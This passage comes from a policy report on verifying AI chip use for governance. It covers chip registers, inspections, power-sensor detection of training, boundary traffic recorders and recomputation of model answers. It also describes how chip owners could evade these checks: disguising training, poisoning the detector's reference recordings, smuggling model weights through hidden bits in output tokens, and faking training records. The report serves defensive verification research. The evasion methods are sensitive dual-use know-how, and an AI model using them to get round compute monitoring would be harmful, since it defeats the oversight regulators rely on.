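A location check could still become part of an off-switch. IAPS describes "region locking", in which a chip shuts down or loses some of its capabilities if nobody can verify its location. False alarms would then be much more serious, because a slow connection could shut down a hospital's computers, rather than just requiring an honest owner to answer a regulator's questions. IAPS estimates that honest chips might fail the strictest timing test more than half the time, so a check that is useful for choosing which sites to inspect could be far too unreliable to control whether chips run. Security flaws could also become more serious. In October, Lava disclosed a flaw in DCGM Exporter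 that let an outsider crash the monitoring without a password. Nvidia has fixed it, and the crash affected only the monitoring, but a similar flaw in a region-locked system could stop the chips as well.

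## Checking chip use without privileged access to the chip

A timed location check requires a response from the chip, but other checks do not. An inspector can count chips, put a sensor on a power cable, copy the traffic between servers, or repeat some of the owner's calculations on another machine. These checks don't need new firmware or a key inside the chip, so they give an intruder no new way to stop a chip from working. They do require access to buildings, cables and records, and their results are usually less precise.

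### Records and inspections

Trade records can expose diversion before anyone visits a site. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, searched Chinese procurement records and found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. In trade data it found 50 shipments of restricted GPUs, worth about $13.4 million, that reached Hong Kong or mainland China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. C4ADS counted only chips named in the documents, so the true volume is almost certainly higher. Investigators can use such records to decide where to look, but not to confirm that a particular buyer still has its chips.

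An inspector needs a list of chips to check against. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a register that gives every advanced chip a unique identifier, backed by random audits. Registration could start at the factories, since fewer than two dozen plants made chips more advanced than the 14 nm generation in 2023 (Ansari). Chips already sold would be harder to register.

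Suppose the register lists 10,000 chips at a site and 500 of them, or 5%, are missing. An inspector who picks 60 serial numbers at random and asks to see those chips has about a 95% chance of discovering that at least one is missing. If only 50 chips were missing, that chance would fall to about 26%, and the inspector would need to check about 600 chips to bring it back to 95%.

The calculation assumes that the inspector chooses the sample from the register. If the owner chose the 60 chips, they would choose ones that were present. An inspector who chose chips at random from the racks would also fail to detect missing chips, because those chips aren't on the racks.

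Before a scheduled visit, an owner could borrow chips from another site or copy serial numbers onto other hardware. Surprise visits, which the draft US law would allow but not require, make this harder, especially if inspectors visit several of the owner's sites on the same day. Between visits, inspectors could rely on tamper-evident cameras, which nuclear inspectors already use. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), suggests them for AI data centres. But even a perfect count of the chips would not show what they are computing.

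### Power and heat

Chips turn almost all their electricity into heat, and both are hard to hide at a large data centre. Ansari gives the example of BLOOM, a language model whose training used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts. A site's electricity meter can reveal consumption on that scale, and infrared images may reveal an undeclared site, but neither can distinguish AI training from a climate simulation.

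A sensor on each GPU's power cable reveals much more, because training has a distinctive cycle. The GPU runs a batch of data through the model, works out how to change the model's weights, and then updates them, which doesn't happen when running a finished model. The GPU draws less power for a moment during the update, because this step depends mainly on memory speed.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cable of an Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI activity. Their classifier distinguished between training a model, running a model and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for language models that were not in its training data.

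They then disguised training in four ways. A classifier trained on three of the disguises caught the fourth at least 99% of the time, except when the fourth mixed small updates to a few added weights with ordinary model use. It caught that disguise only 48% to 88% of the time, but adding a rule to detect the dip in power raised this to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69%, which would itself deter some owners.

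Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, took the opposite approach, using a detector that learns what the declared work looks like and flags anything else, so it needs no examples of forbidden work. On one H200, it flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, disguised or not. When run continuously, it caught all 188 episodes in which training alternated with declared work, with a typical delay of three seconds.

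It also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. In April, Ansari had found no published false-alarm rate for detecting training by its power use, so this is a useful start, but one alarm is too few for a reliable estimate. If the rate held, 100,000 GPUs would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. An inspector would have to ignore isolated alarms and look for many GPUs raising them at the same time, which a large hidden training run would probably cause.

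An owner could also corrupt the recordings of declared work that the detector relies on. Kimpson added 18 windows (90 seconds) of training to the 340 windows (about 28 minutes) of recordings that set the alarm threshold. The detector then missed every window of one run that hid training beside declared work. It raised no extra alarms that would warn the verifier, and it still caught undisguised training in a test. The verifier therefore needs to know what the GPU is really doing during those recordings.

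Both experiments used one GPU, and Kimpson's model had 168 million parameters, far fewer than a frontier model. Kimpson also did not test the detector against an owner who adjusts the disguise to evade it.

A single power meter for a whole data centre would be much cheaper than a probe on every GPU. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) describes a way to pick out the regular rhythm of training steps from a site's total power use. The method was tested on simulated recordings because no real data-centre recordings were available for the study.

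### Recording the traffic

Large training runs use thousands of GPUs that constantly exchange data. Baker and colleagues suggest using network taps to copy a random sample of this traffic, which a verifier could compare with the declared work. Taps between servers could work with existing equipment, but capturing everything that passes between individual GPUs would require changes to proprietary hardware, some of which is in the same package as the chip. The verifier would also need the keys to any encrypted traffic.

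Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, would instead put a recorder on every connection between the data centre and the outside world. It would work as follows:

1. The recorder computes a hash of each group of messages that enters or leaves.
2. It sends only the hashes to the verifier, and the owner stores the messages.
3. Later, the verifier picks hashes at random, and the owner must supply the matching messages to a secure facility for checking.

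The owner can't rewrite the messages afterwards, because altered messages would give different hashes. If the owner misreported 0.1% of the records, 3,200 random checks would have about a 96% chance of finding at least one false record.

An optical splitter would give the owner a copy of everything on the verifier's line, to stop the recorder from secretly sending the verifier anything else. The recorder would overwrite unused parts of each packet and release packets on a fixed schedule to stop the owner from hiding messages in the outgoing traffic.

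An owner could still hide information in the AI model's answers. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that each token (a word or part of a word) could carry about 0.1 hidden bits, even if the verifier recomputed the answers. In their worst case, 200,000 GPUs each produce 2,000 tokens a second, which together would carry 40 million hidden bits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. The recorder also can't prevent secret computation, and it makes the results harder to get out only if the building has no other connection.

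Nobody has built this recorder. A software simulation handled about 39 million bits a second, whereas a typical data-centre connection carries 100 billion. Similar traffic-cleaning devices have reached the higher speed, so the recorder may be able to as well. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration in a few months.

### Repeating some of the work

Power and traffic measurements can show that a declaration looks plausible. A stronger test is to repeat randomly chosen pieces of the declared work on a machine the verifier trusts.

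A verifier could check training by repeating part of it. The owner would save the model's weights at regular intervals, along with the code and the order of the training data. The verifier would choose an interval at random, load the weights saved at its start, repeat the training steps and compare the result with the weights saved at its end. Checking a finished model's answers would require the owner to keep the prompts, the answers, the model version, the settings and the random seed, a number that determines the model's random choices. An exact match could also require a record of the software versions, the requests that the GPU processed together and how the owner divided the work among GPUs.

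Even an honest owner's results may not match exactly, because computers round numbers and the order of additions affects the rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it gets 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. On a GPU, the order can depend on the chip model, the software and how many other requests the GPU is handling. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a model answered the same prompt 1,000 times, always choosing its top-scoring token, and gave 80 different answers.

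Their own method allows for small differences. A language model gives every possible next token a score. The software adds a random number to each score, multiplied by a setting called the temperature, and picks the token with the highest total. If the owner and verifier use the same seed, they add the same random numbers, so an honest owner's choice should differ only because of rounding. If z is a token's total on the verifier's machine, the difference is

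z(verifier's choice) − z(owner's choice).

The difference is zero when the choices match, as they did for more than 98% of tokens. Rounding causes occasional small differences, while a substituted or altered model causes larger or more frequent ones. With 300 tokens, Karvonen and colleagues could almost perfectly detect a provider that had secretly compressed the model's weights to four bits each. Detecting subtler changes took roughly 1,000 to 5,000 tokens.

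The method adds no computing work for the owner. The verifier can process a finished answer three to five times faster than the model generated it, so rechecking 1% of answers would take about 0.2% to 0.3% of the original computing power. Accuracy fell when the owner and verifier used different GPUs. When one used an A100 and the other an H200 to run a 30-billion-parameter model, the basic method couldn't reliably detect the smallest changes. Software that keeps the order of operations constant can remove the differences between their results, but only if the verifier uses the same kind of hardware as the owner.

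Karvonen and colleagues tested finished models, not training. Methods for checking training by recomputing it are less mature, and Baker and colleagues warn that an owner might be able to fake a convincing record of training that never happened.

The owner must also put valuable models and data on the verifier's machine. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier supply and secure the computers and the owner control every connection out of the room that holds them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls such shared facilities "a tall order".

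These checks, like a guarantee processor's, would miss undeclared work, so the verifier also has to show that too little GPU time is unaccounted for to break the rules. Suppose a site runs 10,000 GPUs for 30 days and the checks account for 97% of their time. The other 3% comes to 216,000 GPU-hours. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second per GPU, that is enough time for about 3 × 10²³ operations, far below a cap of 10²⁶. Across a country with a million GPUs, the same 3% would be enough to reach the cap in just over three months.

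### How ready the methods are

Ansari's survey rates the simplest methods as the readiest. It has no separate entries for traffic recorders or for rechecking a model's answers.

| Method | Ansari's rating, April 2026 | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Deployable now | Long use in nuclear verification |
| Register of chips | Near-term | Proposals |
| Site electricity meter | Deployable now for coarse detection | Meters already in place |
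| Recognising training by its power use | Near-term | Experiments on single GPUs, and simulations of whole sites |
| Traffic recorder at the site boundary | Not rated | Design and software simulation |
| Recomputing a model's answers | Not rated | Tests with models of up to 30 billion parameters |
| Recomputing training | Needs research | Published protocols |

Among on-chip methods, he considers software location checks feasible in the near term, while off-switches and trustworthy counting of operations inside the chip still need research. A government acting soon could therefore count chips and check roughly where they are, but would have to wait for a dependable way to verify what they compute.

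### External and on-chip methods compared

| Method | What it detects | What it discloses | What a fault can break | Cooperation needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection against a register | Missing chips | The site's layout and stock of chips | The count | Entry to the site |
| Power sensor | Work of an undeclared kind | Patterns of use, and possibly details of the model | The monitoring | Access to cables and honest reference recordings |
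| Traffic recorder | Traffic that doesn't match the declaration | Hashes, or the content itself if the device leaks | Nothing if it only copies, but the network connection if traffic passes through it | Access to every connection and long storage of data |
| Recomputation | False declarations | Models and data, inside a secure facility | The comparison | Complete records and a shared facility |
| On-chip reporting | The chip's identity, software or rough location | The contents of the report | The reporting | A connection to the chip |
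| On-chip usage licence | Use beyond the licence | Usage, if the issuer asks for it | The chip's operation | Regular renewals |

On-chip methods, such as a guarantee processor, could be more precise because they observe the computation directly, whereas a verifier using a sensor on a cable can only infer the computation from the sensor's readings.

External devices are easier to replace than chips when someone finds a flaw. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100s with an unfixable security flaw would cost $120 billion, at $30,000 each. Fitting a separate sensor to every GPU would still mean making and installing millions of devices. One sensor per rack would be cheaper but would leave more computing time unexplained.

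Most external methods depend on the owner to let people in and keep records. An owner who refuses can't hide the refusal, but the chips keep working. A usage licence doesn't depend on the owner's cooperation, but a fault in the licence system could shut down an honest owner's chips.

Whistleblowers and intelligence agencies can help when a chip owner won't cooperate. Baker and colleagues count 287 people credited on OpenAI's GPT-4, excluding Microsoft staff, and 1,254 on Google's first Gemini models. Many of these people might notice a large secret project, though Baker and colleagues add that automation could reduce their numbers.

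### Why a recorder can leak but not switch off a chip

A current probe clamps around a cable and senses its magnetic field, and an optical splitter copies the light in a fibre. Neither sends anything to the chip. An intruder who took over either kind of recorder could not use it to command the GPU to stop, because the GPU would have no function for receiving that command. However, traffic passes through the recorder that Cankaya and colleagues propose. If it failed or someone sabotaged it, the GPUs would still run, but customers might not be able to reach them.

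Checking chip use without privileged access leaves secrets more exposed. A recorder that copies unencrypted traffic may hold prompts, answers or parts of a model. Even a power trace can reveal information, because the current depends on the calculation. Gargiulo and Kulp cite studies that used physical signals from chips to recover the structure and weights of AI models, and others that reconstructed users' text from the internal routing of some language models. A verifier who only wanted to know whether a GPU was training could therefore collect data that would help a spy copy the model.

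Baker and colleagues recommend simple, published designs that both sides use and inspect, with no internet connection. Without a connection, the device couldn't send its recordings to a distant spy or receive a command from one. The verifier could also record less. Gargiulo and Kulp sampled the current 10 million times a second, but their classifier did almost as well with one sample in 256. A slower sensor should reveal less about the model, though they didn't measure how much would still leak.
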